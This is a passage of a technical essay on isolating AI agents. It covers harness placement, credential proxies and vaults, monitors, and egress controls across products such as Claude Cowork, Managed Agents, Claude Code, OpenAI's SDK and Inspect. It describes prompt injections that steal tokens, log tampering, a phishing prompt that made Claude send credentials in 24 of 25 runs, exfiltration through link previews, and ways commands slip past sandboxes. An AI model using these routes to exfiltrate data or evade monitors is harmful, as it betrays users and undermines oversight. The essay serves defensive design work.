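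By then Anthropic was already moving Cowork off users' computers. On 7 July 2026 it brought Cowork to the web and phones, with tasks that continue when no device is online (MacRumors, 2026). Sessions now run in the cloud by default, according to Android Authority.

The cloud version puts the agent loop and the code it runs back in the same sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session, which runs on Anthropic's servers and is destroyed when the session ends. All traffic from the sandbox has to go through an outside proxy that nothing in the sandbox can reconfigure. The only credentials in the sandbox are session tokens that expire within hours. If the agent uses a connector, such as a link to the user's email, Anthropic's servers make the call and the connector's token never enters the sandbox.

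The first design was split up because a virtual machine on a user's laptop might not start. In the cloud, Anthropic controls the machines and can presumably replace a sandbox that fails, so the loop can go back inside without making the product as fragile. Hosted agents don't always keep the loop inside, though. Anthropic's Managed Agents also began in a single container and later moved the harness out.

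The user's computer is now outside the boundary, but the agent can still reach it. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local MCP servers, the browser and direct control of the computer as functions that work through the desktop app. Anthropic says the app limits file access to connected folders and checks each request against the user's permissions. The user's files therefore still depend on checks in an application, as in the split design, although the agent can't reach the computer at all when the app is closed.

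Users also lose some privacy, because Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens. People with the newest version of Claude, which combines chat and Cowork, can no longer choose to run tasks locally. On the individual Pro and Max plans, local sessions continue only for tasks started on the user's device before 6 October 2026. Existing desktop deployments in companies can still use local sessions.

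### Credentials, monitors and weights

A whole-agent boundary protects the host from the agent, but not the contents of the sandbox from code the agent runs there. When the agent tests a repository, every package the tests load runs in the same sandbox as the harness, the conversation and any secrets.

**Credentials** are safe only if they stay outside the sandbox. The harness needs a key for the model service, so enclosing it creates a problem that the tool-call placement avoids. If the builder gives the harness the key directly, any code in the sandbox can reach it. Anthropic's guide and NemoClaw both solve this with a credential proxy. The agent and any malicious package can still use the model through the proxy, but they can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

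**Monitors** are more exposed. The harness's permission checks are inside the sandbox, and usually the session log is too. If the agent's commands run with the same privileges as the harness, they may be able to change both. Pirch and colleagues, for example, tampered with logs in an attack on NemoClaw. OpenShell reduces the risk by giving its supervisor more privileges than the agent and by sending logs to the gateway, where code in the sandbox can't edit them.

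The builder can also monitor the agent from the proxy. Anthropic notes that if the harness sends its model requests to a proxy outside the sandbox, the proxy receives them in readable form and can inspect them. If the harness sends the whole conversation with each request, as Codex does, a monitor at the proxy can check earlier tool calls and their results without trusting the log in the sandbox. But a compromised harness could send a false history, and the monitor would miss anything a program in the sandbox did that wasn't reported to the model. A virtual machine makes those actions even harder to detect, because security software on the host can't inspect what happens inside it.

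Model weights normally stay on a remote inference server, so putting the whole agent inside the boundary has little effect on their security. If the builder runs the model on the same computer as the agent, the model server should stay outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's OpenShell supports this by giving the agent a fixed internal address for model requests and keeping the real server's address and keys out of the sandbox. If a research agent at an AI company needs the weights in its sandbox, any code the agent runs can read them, and only egress controls keep a copy from leaving.

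## Putting only the tool calls inside the boundary

A builder can also protect the harness from hostile code by running the harness outside the sandbox. The harness then runs on infrastructure the builder trusts, such as a company's own backend, and sends commands to a sandbox that holds little more than a shell and some files.

Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) includes a working version in about 90 lines of code. (Rivet sells infrastructure for hosting agents this way.) The harness offers the model three tools: run a command, write a file and read a file. Each tool is a short function in the harness's process that forwards the request to the sandbox and returns the result, so none of the model's commands run on the harness's machine.

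### Why Anthropic split up Managed Agents

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, started with the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container. According to Anthropic, this helped because editing a file was an ordinary system call and nobody had to design interfaces between services.

When a container failed, the whole session was lost, and when one stopped responding, engineers had to recover it. From outside, they could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a crashed container looked the same. To find the cause, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, but the container often held user data, so in practice Anthropic couldn't debug it.

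Customers also wanted Claude to work on systems inside their private networks. The harness was designed on the assumption that everything it worked on would be in its own container, so customers had to either connect their networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The container also held credentials, next to the code Claude wrote. An attacker could steal these tokens with a prompt injection that simply got Claude to read its own environment, then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Narrowing their permissions would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token.

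The new design, which Anthropic described in April 2026, separates the log, the harness and the sandbox, and connects them with a few function calls.

The harness acts by calling `execute(name, input)`, which returns a string. To run the tests in the repository task, it passes the name of the shell tool and the test command, and gets back the output. The harness has no information about what kind of machine runs the command. It can also use several sandboxes in one session, but Claude then has to decide where to send each piece of work. Anthropic says earlier models couldn't do this well enough.

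`provision({resources})` builds a sandbox from a standard recipe. If a container dies during the tests, the harness receives an ordinary tool error and passes it to Claude. If Claude decides to retry, the harness can provision a replacement.

The remaining calls let a session continue even if the harness itself crashes. As the harness works, it records each step in the session log with `emitEvent(id, event)`. After a crash, the service starts a new harness with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event, so it needs nothing stored inside the old one.

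A builder who copies this design needs to think about calls that are in progress when the harness crashes. If the crash happens after the sandbox has run a command but before the result is logged, the new harness can't tell from the log whether the command ran. Retrying the command is harmless if it only runs tests, but it could send a payment twice.

### What the speed figures measure

The split also made sessions start faster. In the old design, every session waited for its container to start, copy the repository and fetch pending events before the model could produce anything, even if the session never ran a command. Now the model can start before any container exists. The median time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of the response, fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

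These figures don't mean that tasks finish 60% sooner. A session that runs tests still needs a container, so some of the waiting may happen later, although Anthropic says the container can start while Claude is reasoning. The baseline was also a design that prepared a full container for every session, so a builder who already keeps sandboxes ready should expect a smaller gain.

A separate harness is also easier to change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless. When the harness is separate from the sandboxes, engineers can remove such code without touching the sandboxes.

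### Who runs the loop, and who runs the commands?

OpenAI added a similar design to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in April 2026. The harness handles the agent loop, model calls, approvals, tracing and recovery, while the sandbox runs commands, holds files and installs packages. OpenAI considers running the harness inside the sandbox convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts orchestration in the same place as the work the model directs.

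OpenAI's documentation describes the same separation as Anthropic's design, although VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's approach lacked it. The two differ in who runs the loop, which is usually the customer's application in OpenAI's version and Anthropic in Managed Agents.

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of saved state. The first restores the harness's side of the work, including the conversation and pending approvals. The second reconnects to an existing sandbox. The third is a snapshot of the workspace, which the builder can use to fill a new sandbox. Saving the conversation alone therefore doesn't make it possible to recover files from a sandbox that no longer exists.

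OpenAI's design specifies the sandbox in the settings for each run, not in the agent's definition. The same agent can run with a hosted provider, in Docker, or in a temporary workspace directly on a developer's machine, which OpenAI suggests for quick local development. A reviewer therefore can't tell how strong the agent's boundary is from the agent's code alone.

The other is an optional memory feature. By default, it keeps notes from earlier runs in the sandbox's workspace and adds a summary of them to the start of later runs. If code in the sandbox can edit that summary, an attacker may be able to influence the next task even though the harness hasn't been compromised.

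**Self-hosted sandboxes.** In May 2026, Anthropic began letting customers supply the sandbox for Managed Agents while it kept running the loop. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a queue where Anthropic puts each session. A worker program on the customer's infrastructure claims the session, runs each tool call that Claude requests and sends back the result. The worker only needs to make outgoing connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming traffic.

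The customer decides what the "sandbox" is. In Anthropic's introductory example, the worker runs commands directly on the computer where it is installed. Anthropic tells users to keep their Claude API key off that computer because the agent's tool calls could read the key. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting the network, protecting the worker's key and isolating tools from one another. Anthropic can't inspect the customer's sandbox or detect a compromised package in it.

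Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. They are stored there, but the inputs and outputs of tool calls still go to Anthropic because the model needs them. If the agent opens a source file, Anthropic receives the part the agent reads. Anthropic also keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. This may be fine for a company that mainly wants its builds to run next to internal services, but the announcement would mislead a company that can't let the contents of its files leave.

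Anthropic also offers versions that run more of the system on the customer's side. Customers can host the whole Managed Agents service, and Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes an option to run complete Claude Code sessions inside the customer's network. Anthropic recommends its own hosting for most enterprises because customers who host sessions need engineers to maintain the setup.

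Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's own code runs in Inspect's main evaluation process, and only the work it sends through a function called `sandbox()` runs in the container. Adding a container to a test therefore doesn't move the tools into it.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a model without internet access. Inspect's default Docker configuration blocks network access, but only for programs inside the container. A web search tool still works, and so does any custom tool that makes requests from the evaluation process. A custom Docker configuration replaces Inspect's default entirely, including the network block, and Docker allows outgoing traffic by default.

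Inspect is stricter about files. By default, it doesn't allow a Docker sandbox to write to any folder on the host, because an agent with one writable folder might change the configuration of later tests. Inspect also addresses part of the problem with interrupted calls. It can retry a command that times out, but tool developers can turn this off for commands that aren't safe to repeat.

### Claude Code's sandbox for single commands

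Claude Code uses a lighter version of the same idea. The harness and the shell commands both run on the user's computer, but the operating system restricts each command. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the user or an automatic reviewer must approve new network destinations.

This sandbox led to the 84% fall in permission prompts, because Claude Code can run a command without asking when the operating system already limits the damage it can do. The figure measures how much less often Claude interrupts people, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

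The main weakness is that the process outside the sandbox can run commands without it. Some legitimate commands fail under the sandbox's restrictions, so Anthropic lets Claude ask to rerun a blocked command without them. In manual mode the user decides whether to allow this. In auto mode a second model decides, and in the mode that skips permission checks the command runs without review. If the user has written a rule that always allows a certain command, the rule also lets it run outside the sandbox. Someone who added the rule to avoid a repetitive prompt may not have meant to allow that.

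Users can turn these retries off. When the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, which is another default worth changing. The sandbox is off until someone enables it, and on Windows it works only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

Anthropic says this sandbox isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs because it restricts only shell commands. For those runs, Anthropic recommends putting the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program.

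A harness outside the sandbox can also fail at start-up. Claude Code had flaws that let a project's settings take effect before the user had trusted the folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the public record of one such flaw, rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 1.0.111, and people with automatic updates received the fix.

Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

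Claude Code now waits for the user to trust a folder before it uses the project's settings, but people may trust a folder without reading its settings. Anthropic has since limited what those settings can do. Until version 2.1.285, for example, a project could re-enable unsandboxed retries for a user who had disabled them in their personal settings. A harness on a company's backend avoids this problem if it never loads its own settings from the repository. It can still pass the repository's written instructions to the model. Those instructions may influence the model's tool calls, but they can't change the harness's rules.

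### When is the boundary complete?

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, state precisely what isolation has to achieve. In their system, an agent must attach a mathematical proof to every tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract, such as a spending limit. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. This is useless if the agent can act without going through the Airlock, so their guarantees assume that:

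- the agent affects the world, and the records used in the checks, only through calls that the Airlock selects from its requests
- each call receives only its stated input from the agent, and that input is fixed when the call starts
- what happens during the call doesn't depend on anything else the agent is doing

The "agent" here includes the model, the harness that drives it and every process they start, so the harness gets no special trust. In the designs above, the harness does the Airlock's job. A builder who wants to apply the condition therefore has to be confident that the harness is as reliable as the Airlock is meant to be.

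Suppose a tool runs with a given input from a given starting state. If the condition holds, every outcome that is possible while an agent is running is also possible with none of the agent's processes running, whichever agent it is. A builder can therefore study each tool's possible outcomes once, without an agent present, and the conclusions also hold for a hostile agent or next year's model.

A spending limit can fail if the agent can also spend money without going through the Airlock. Suppose the limit is €2,000 and the ledger shows €900 spent. The agent asks to spend another €1,000, and the Airlock correctly approves this because the total would be €1,900. But if the agent also has direct access to the account and has already spent €300 that way, the real total is €2,200, which is over the limit.

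The builder could try to allow for this by assuming that the agent might spend any amount directly. The Airlock would then have to refuse every payment, because none would be provably safe. Removing the direct access is usually better. Ciliberto and colleagues point out, though, that complete isolation is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent had a separate card that could never spend more than €100, the builder could set aside €100 of the budget and keep the guarantee.

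### Where real systems fall short

The systems in this section run some tools outside the sandbox. The condition can still hold, because the harness can check each call. But the sandbox's limits don't apply to those tools, so each one keeps whatever authority its own process has.

In Claude Code, the built-in file and web tools follow permission rules separate from the sandbox's. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, the built-in file-reading tool can still open it. Local MCP servers have the user's full access, as do hooks, the commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Claude Cowork gained a similar exception when Anthropic moved its agent loop and local MCP servers onto the host.

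Self-hosted sandboxes have a version of this problem inside the boundary. If the customer's worker offers its own tools or MCP servers, they run with the worker's permissions. The agent's shell commands can also change the local copy of a memory store that is supposed to be read-only. The changes don't reach Anthropic's copy, but later tool calls in the same session may read them.

The requirement that each call receive only its stated input is easier to overlook. Claude Code lets users list commands that always run outside the sandbox, for tools that don't work inside it. Anthropic warns that some of these tools read instructions from a file in the project folder. Claude can edit that file and then run the approved command, so the command's text doesn't show everything the tool will do.

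Pushing code can raise the same issue. If the harness reviews a change and then tells the sandbox to push, a process still running in the sandbox might change the files before the push. The harness can avoid this by pushing exactly the version it reviewed.

Inspect has a similar problem when a tool reads a file for the agent. Unless the tool's author specifies which user's permissions apply, Inspect uses the sandbox's default user, which may be the administrator. The agent could then read a file through the tool that its own commands weren't allowed to open.

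| System | Who runs the harness | Where commands run | What the command sandbox doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | Anthropic | A sandbox in Anthropic's cloud | MCP servers and other tools outside the sandbox |
| Self-hosted sandboxes | Anthropic | Whatever the customer provides | Remote MCP servers |
| OpenAI's sandbox agents | Usually the customer's application | Docker, a hosted provider or the developer's machine | Tools the application runs itself |
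| Inspect | The person running the test | Usually Docker | Custom tool code, web search |
| Claude Code | The user's computer | The same computer, with limits from the operating system | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, excluded commands and approved retries |

### Harness inside or outside?

Rivet says the industry is moving towards running the harness outside the boundary, and points to recent products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp. But Rivet has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and there are counterexamples. Cowork's cloud version put the loop back inside, and many people still run Claude Code in a container.

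Running the harness inside the sandbox is more convenient, because a company can create a sandbox, start an existing harness in it and pass along the user's messages. Chase adds that the agent has direct access to its files.

Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* shows most clearly the work involved in moving the harness out of the sandbox. His company's agent serves whole engineering teams. Existing harnesses read their saved instructions and memories from local files, but the company wanted to share these among users and keep them after a sandbox was gone, so it put them in a database. The model still uses ordinary tools for reading and writing files, and the harness sends each request to the database or the sandbox depending on the file's path.

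Luzzardi prefers this to giving the model separate memory tools, partly because he thinks AI companies train their models on harnesses that resemble Claude Code. But if the model searches for a memory file with a shell command, the command runs in the sandbox, where the file doesn't exist. The company tells the model not to do this and tries to catch it when it does, but neither always works. This is mostly a reliability problem, because the command can't reach the database and so can't damage it. The company also has to adapt its system whenever Claude Code gains a feature that assumes local files.

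Latency is a fairly weak reason to run the harness inside the sandbox. Rivet estimates that running it outside adds about 10 milliseconds per tool call when both machines are in the same data centre, or 3 seconds for a task with 300 calls. If the builder also suspends the sandbox between commands, and it takes 25 milliseconds to wake, as Luzzardi reports for his provider, the total is 10.5 seconds. That is small compared with the time the model takes to write 300 replies. If the machines are far apart, 100 milliseconds per call is plausible, which adds 30 seconds. In that case, a builder should combine small operations or move the machines closer together.

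Recovering from failures is easier when the harness runs outside the sandbox. Builds can use up a sandbox's memory or corrupt its files, and a harness in the same sandbox may fail with it. A harness outside can report the failure and start again. It can also wake a sleeping sandbox for a scheduled task, and let people read old sessions without starting a sandbox. But the harness then becomes a long-running program that has to survive its own crashes and software updates. Luzzardi's company handles this with a commercial service that saves progress after each turn.

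People disagree most about security. With the harness outside, the keys and the session log can stay out of the sandbox, and an attacker who controls the sandbox can't simply copy the agent's code and prompts. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, adds that this design lets a builder give a tool more access than the model's code gets. For example, the builder can give the agent a web search tool without giving every script it runs internet access. When everything shares one sandbox, the scripts usually get the same access as the tool.

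A commenter on the Hacker News thread *The agent harness belongs outside the sandbox* sees that extra access as the danger. Harnesses change so quickly that the commenter barely trusts them more than the model. If a harness can do something the model can't, and the model can trigger it under some conditions, the builder should assume that the model will find those conditions. Claude Code's unsandboxed retries show why this worry is reasonable.

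Campos and the commenter worry about different failures. Moving the harness out of the sandbox protects it from code running there, while enclosing the harness protects everything else from mistakes in it. A builder can get much of both protections by running the harness outside the command sandbox but inside its own boundary, with access only to the model service, the log and the few tools it needs. Anthropic documents a simple version for Claude Code, in which the command sandbox runs inside a container or virtual machine, although some containers require a weaker inner sandbox.

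None of this changes much for model weights while they stay on a remote inference server. Ben Guo of Zo Computer, whom Chase quotes, chose to separate the harness from the sandbox partly because it might one day make sense to run the harness on a machine with GPUs. If that machine also held the weights, a flaw in the harness could expose them. An AI company that uses this arrangement for speed should still keep a boundary between the harness and the inference server.

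## Keeping credentials out of the agent's hands

Moving the harness out of the sandbox keeps the key for the model service away from the agent's code, but the repository task also needs a credential for the code host. The commands that copy the repository and push the change run inside the sandbox, so the easiest way to make them work is to put that credential there.

Some hosted agents receive secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts. Cursor's cloud agent can read any secret that a user stores this way, according to the company's *Secrets & Network*. GitHub gives secrets to its Copilot cloud agent in the same form and masks their values in the session logs.

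Masking hides the token from people who read the logs, but code can still read it. A program normally passes its environment variables to every program it starts, so when the agent runs the tests, the test runner and every package the tests load can read the token. Anthropic tells users of its cloud sessions that any command Claude runs can read nearly all the variables they set, and that everyone who shares the environment can read them too.

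Credentials stored in files are just as exposed. Mounting a folder as read-only stops the agent from changing it, but not from copying a password out of it. Anthropic warns about API keys, cloud credentials, git's saved passwords and package registry tokens, and suggests giving the agent copies of only the source files the task needs.

Pasting a token into the conversation, as the user did in NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial, is no safer. According to *Managed Agents*, a reference file that appears to belong to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, keys in prompts stay in the session's event history. (The skill is a set of instructions for building on Anthropic's services, and it comes with Claude Code.)

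### Where is the repository token in Managed Agents?

When Anthropic's Managed Agents service sets up a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to copy the code in. Anthropic says it also adds the token to the local git remote, the saved address git uses for pulling and pushing. The agent can then run an ordinary push command and, according to Anthropic, never handles the token.

This description fits two different designs. In one, the saved address contains the token, so the token sits in a plain-text file in the sandbox. Any program there can read it, even though the agent never has to handle it. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, hi120ki understood Anthropic this way and described the token as embedded in the remote, but also concluded that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials, which seems hard to reconcile with that design.

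In the other design, git's requests go through a proxy that holds the token. *Managed Agents* explicitly describes this design, in which the token never enters the container and a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after each request leaves the sandbox. This also fits better with Anthropic's stated aim of making tokens unreachable from where Claude's code runs. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* explains that the service uses the token for cloning and pushing and never returns it in API responses, but this doesn't rule out the token entering the container.

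The strong version of the claim is therefore probably true. The customer's application gives the token to Anthropic, whose proxy attaches it to requests to GitHub. The sandbox holds only the code. A builder who depends on this can start a session with a disposable token and search the sandbox for it. The same check is useful for other products, because a vendor can truthfully say that the agent never handles a token even if every program in the sandbox can read it.

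### Vaults and placeholders

For other services, Managed Agents keeps credentials in a vault, a store outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends one vault for each end user. The customer's application puts the credentials in the vault and specifies which vault to use when it starts a session.

When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request goes through a proxy and carries a token that identifies only the session. The proxy uses that token to fetch the right credential from the vault, sends it to the service, and holds it only during the call. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever receives the credential, so a flaw in the harness can't leak it.

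The application still has to attach the right vault. If it attaches another customer's by mistake, the agent will act as that customer, even though no secret has leaked.

An MCP server isn't always available, and many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable. For these programs, the vault puts a meaningless placeholder in the variable, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when the program sends a request, much as NemoClaw does with the key for the model. A malicious package that reads the variable gets only the placeholder. If the builder has limited the key to certain hosts, the proxy makes the swap only for requests to those hosts.

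OpenAI offers almost the same arrangement for the sandboxes it hosts. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes it for agents on Google's Gemini API, where the sandbox holds a dummy GitHub token. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version in which the real key stays on the host computer.

A proxy has to read a request before it can change it, but most requests are encrypted from the program to the service. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again, which works for any web service but requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, so the builder may have to redirect their traffic at the network level. Or the builder can provide a custom tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox. This avoids the decryption,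 but someone has to write and maintain the tool.

Placeholders don't work for programs that use the secret to compute a signature instead of sending it, as many tools for Amazon's cloud do, because a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises builders to keep such a credential in their own application and let the agent request the operation through a tool.

Credentials can also reach the sandbox through replies. If a script uses the stored secret to request a temporary token, the service sends back a real token, and the proxy passes it into the sandbox unchanged. Anthropic tells builders to do this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker has a setting that lets the real token into the sandbox, with a warning that this weakens the isolation.

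Builders should also check where in a request the proxy makes the replacement. Most services expect a key in a header, one of the labelled fields at the start of a web request. Anthropic's vaults can limit the replacement to headers, but by default they also make it in the body. Anthropic considers the body riskier because agents often build it from the content they are working on.

Neither Anthropic's placeholders nor OpenAI's cover sandboxes that customers host themselves. Anthropic suggests that these customers run their own proxy. Some hosting companies provide one, and Anthropic mentions that Vercel's firewall adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox.

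### Tokens that can be cancelled separately

Sometimes the sandbox has to hold a working credential. In the first version of Claude Cowork, for example, code in the virtual machine could have copied its session token. The protection was that the token allowed little and could be revoked separately from the user's own credentials.

Self-hosted sandboxes for Managed Agents have a similar pair of secrets. The worker program holds a key for the customer's whole queue, and each session can have its own secret, which the worker uses instead. Anthropic tells customers to pass a session's secret only into that session's sandbox. Anyone who stole the worker's key could interfere with every session in the queue. Customers who run untrusted code can limit the damage by giving each group of users a separate queue and key.

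Being able to cancel a token helps only if someone finds out that it has leaked. Anthropic checks a worker's key on every request, so a cancelled key fails the next time anyone uses it. Anthropic may detect unusual use of a key, but it can't know that the key has leaked.

Vaults differ in how quickly a change reaches sessions that are already running. Anthropic rereads the stored credentials periodically, so replacing or deleting one takes effect without a restart. With OpenAI's placeholders, an existing sandbox keeps using the old secret, so the builder has to start a new session to use the new one. OpenAI also points out that deleting a stored credential doesn't cancel the original token. Anyone with a copy could still use it, so after a suspected leak the builder should cancel the token with the service that issued it.

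### The same push under two designs

Suppose the agent in the repository task fixed the test, but a malicious dependency hijacked it along the way. The token's location determines what the attacker can take.

In one design, the builder puts a GitHub token in the sandbox's environment when the sandbox starts, so that git can use it to push. A malicious dependency can then read the token while the tests run, before the agent is ready to push. An attacker who gets a copy out of the sandbox can use it from their own computer, where neither the sandbox nor the harness's checks apply. If the token covers 40 repositories and expires in 90 days, the attacker may have access to all 40 until it expires or someone revokes it.

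Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the other design, which Claude Code on the web uses. Git in the sandbox uses a scoped credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy verifies it, attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push. The real token stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers between uses.

| What the hijacked agent could do | Token in the sandbox's environment | Token held by a proxy |
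|---|---|---|
| Copy the repository token | Yes | No |
| Give an attacker access after the session | Yes, until the token expires or someone cancels it | Not with the real token |
| Reach other repositories | All those the token covers | Only those the proxy allows |
| Copy the source code out | Yes, if the network rules permit it | Yes, if the network rules permit it |
| Push a harmful change to this repository | Yes | Yes |

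The hijacked agent can still copy the scoped credential. If the proxy accepts requests from outside the sandbox, an attacker can use the copy there until it expires. A builder who adopts this design should make the credential expire with the session and have the proxy accept it only from that sandbox.

### An employee pastes a harmful prompt

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled exercise to test an attack that reaches the agent through its user. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a normal request from a colleague to run a prompt, and the employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code. Most of it read like routine instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

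The test used a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often phishing works in general or how many employees would fall for it. For this prompt, 24 successes in 25 attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 80% to nearly 100%, which is far too high for a builder to rely on the model to refuse.

Anthropic explains that the model's training and the automatic checks around it depend heavily on what the user wants. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a web page or a README, because those don't come from the user. Here the user had typed the instructions, so Anthropic thinks there was nothing unusual for a check to catch. It adds that a human contractor would have done the same.

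That may be too generous. Sending credentials to an unfamiliar address is suspicious no matter who asks, and a careful contractor might at least have checked with the employee. A model could probably learn to check more often. But people have good reasons to move their own credentials, and a deceived employee may well say yes when asked to confirm.

Anthropic names two boundaries, either of which would have worked here. Egress controls could have blocked the request to the outside address, whatever the user intended. A file boundary could have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, and would also protect against an attacker who finds a way out that the egress controls permit.

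The deceived person was also the one operating the agent. Claude Code's command sandbox, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, lets commands read files and lets the user approve new network destinations, so a user who believed the request was genuine might have approved this destination. Protecting against a deceived user requires either a rule that the user can't waive in the moment or keeping the credentials off the machine where the agent runs.

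The prompt remained a risk after the test. When people at Anthropic shared it in the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. Anthropic added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### Is a narrow token enough?

A builder could also leave the token in the sandbox and limit what it allows. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* explains that when a customer connects cloud storage, the sandbox gets a token that opens only the directories named in the agent's configuration. OpenAI also describes running sandboxes with narrow credentials while the harness keeps the more sensitive ones.

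Anthropic accepts that narrowing a token's permissions is an obvious protection, but it didn't rely on this in Managed Agents because that would have meant assuming limits on what a model can do with the token, and models keep improving.

People also misjudge what permissions allow, even when the model does nothing clever. Claude Code can watch a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) and reply to reviewers' comments through the user's GitHub account. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that some repositories start automated jobs when someone comments, including jobs that deploy infrastructure. In such a repository, an agent with permission to comment may also be able to change live systems. The blog post *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes an agent whose GitHub token was restricted to two repositories but still let it post in public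 repositories outside those two.

The available permissions may also be too coarse. Anthropic lists the same minimum GitHub permission for copying a private repository as for creating pull requests, so an agent that only needs to read also gets write access. According to *Managed Agents*, GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens separate read access from write access.

Narrow tokens are simple, though, and they work with programs that need the secret to compute a signature. A credential proxy is one more piece of software that can fail, as Anthropic's allowlist proxy did, and it often holds many keys. A proxy is probably not worth building for a token that can only read one public dataset.

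Anthropic's argument also applies to some extent to its own solution. If the agent can use a token through a proxy, the builder still has to guess what a capable model could do with that access. Keeping the token out of the sandbox means the agent can use it only through the proxy, where the builder can check, log and stop requests. The token's permissions and the proxy's rules still determine what a request can do. For an important repository, I'd be wary of a design that only keeps the token out of the sandbox or only limits its permissions, so the builder should do both.

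### Misusing access without holding the secret

A hijacked agent that can't read the repository token can still push a backdoor, because the proxy attaches the real token to any push its rules allow. The push looks to GitHub like a normal change from an authorised user.

Some proxies refuse particular kinds of request. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, for example, the default policy blocked the push. Refusing all writes works well for an agent that only reads, but it doesn't help once the builder has to allow pushes.

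The rules in Claude Code's GitHub proxy have changed over time, so old descriptions can mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic introduced the proxy in 2025, it said that the proxy checked, for example, that the agent was pushing only to the configured branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy blocks the deletion of branches but doesn't limit which branches a push can update. Anyone who wants to protect the main branch has to restrict pushes to it on GitHub itself.

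In another respect, the proxy appears to have become stricter. Anthropic used to warn that a session could access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account. The proxy now rejects API requests for repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session. It also blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface, which is used to query and change data, so some GitHub features no longer work from a session.

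Hiding a key can even make it available to more agents. When someone adds a secret to one of Anthropic's cloud environments, the proxy uses it in every session there, whoever started the session, until someone deletes it. Sessions can also reach nearly all the hosts listed for that secret, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them. In a shared environment, adding one key can give all the organisation's agents access to a new service, although nobody can read the key. Under OpenAI's restricted network access, the builder has to allow the connection to a host and the use of the secret there separately.

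The builder can decide which tool operations to offer the agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent has a GitHub connection but can only search for issues and read them. Managed Agents runs tool calls automatically by default, but the builder can make the session pause for approval before a particular tool runs (*Managed Agents*). That makes sense for rare, serious actions such as merging a change or sending a payment, and a separate machine can hold the authority to approve them.

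Misuse of this kind is hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions steer an agent into sending data out through a permitted tool, the log records only a successful, authorised call. It may also be unclear who acted. When Claude answers a reviewer on GitHub, the reply appears under the user's name, labelled as written by Claude Code. Anthropic hasn't decided whether agents should have their own identities or inherit the user's, and suspects the answer will be a mixture. A separate account for the agent would at least let a company see what the agent did and suspend it without locking out the employee.

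## Restricting the network

A credential proxy keeps the repository token away from a hijacked agent, but the agent can still copy the source code out of the sandbox if the network lets it.

Network rules can stop an agent from sending data out whether or not the model recognises the attack. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the link previews an agent read, and the agent sent data out in about 89% of 480 runs. Safety checks on the agent's output missed 95% of the successful attacks. Defences in the prompt helped little, while network controls such as a domain allowlist were considerably more effective. The agent used a small open model, so the 89% is a poor guide to current products. The advantage of an allowlist should carry over better, because an allowlist blocks requests to unlisted domains whichever model produced them.

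### One way out

Egress control usually makes a proxy the sandbox's only way out, as in Anthropic's hardened container. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist and records the request. A program that tries to look up or contact another host directly gets an error.

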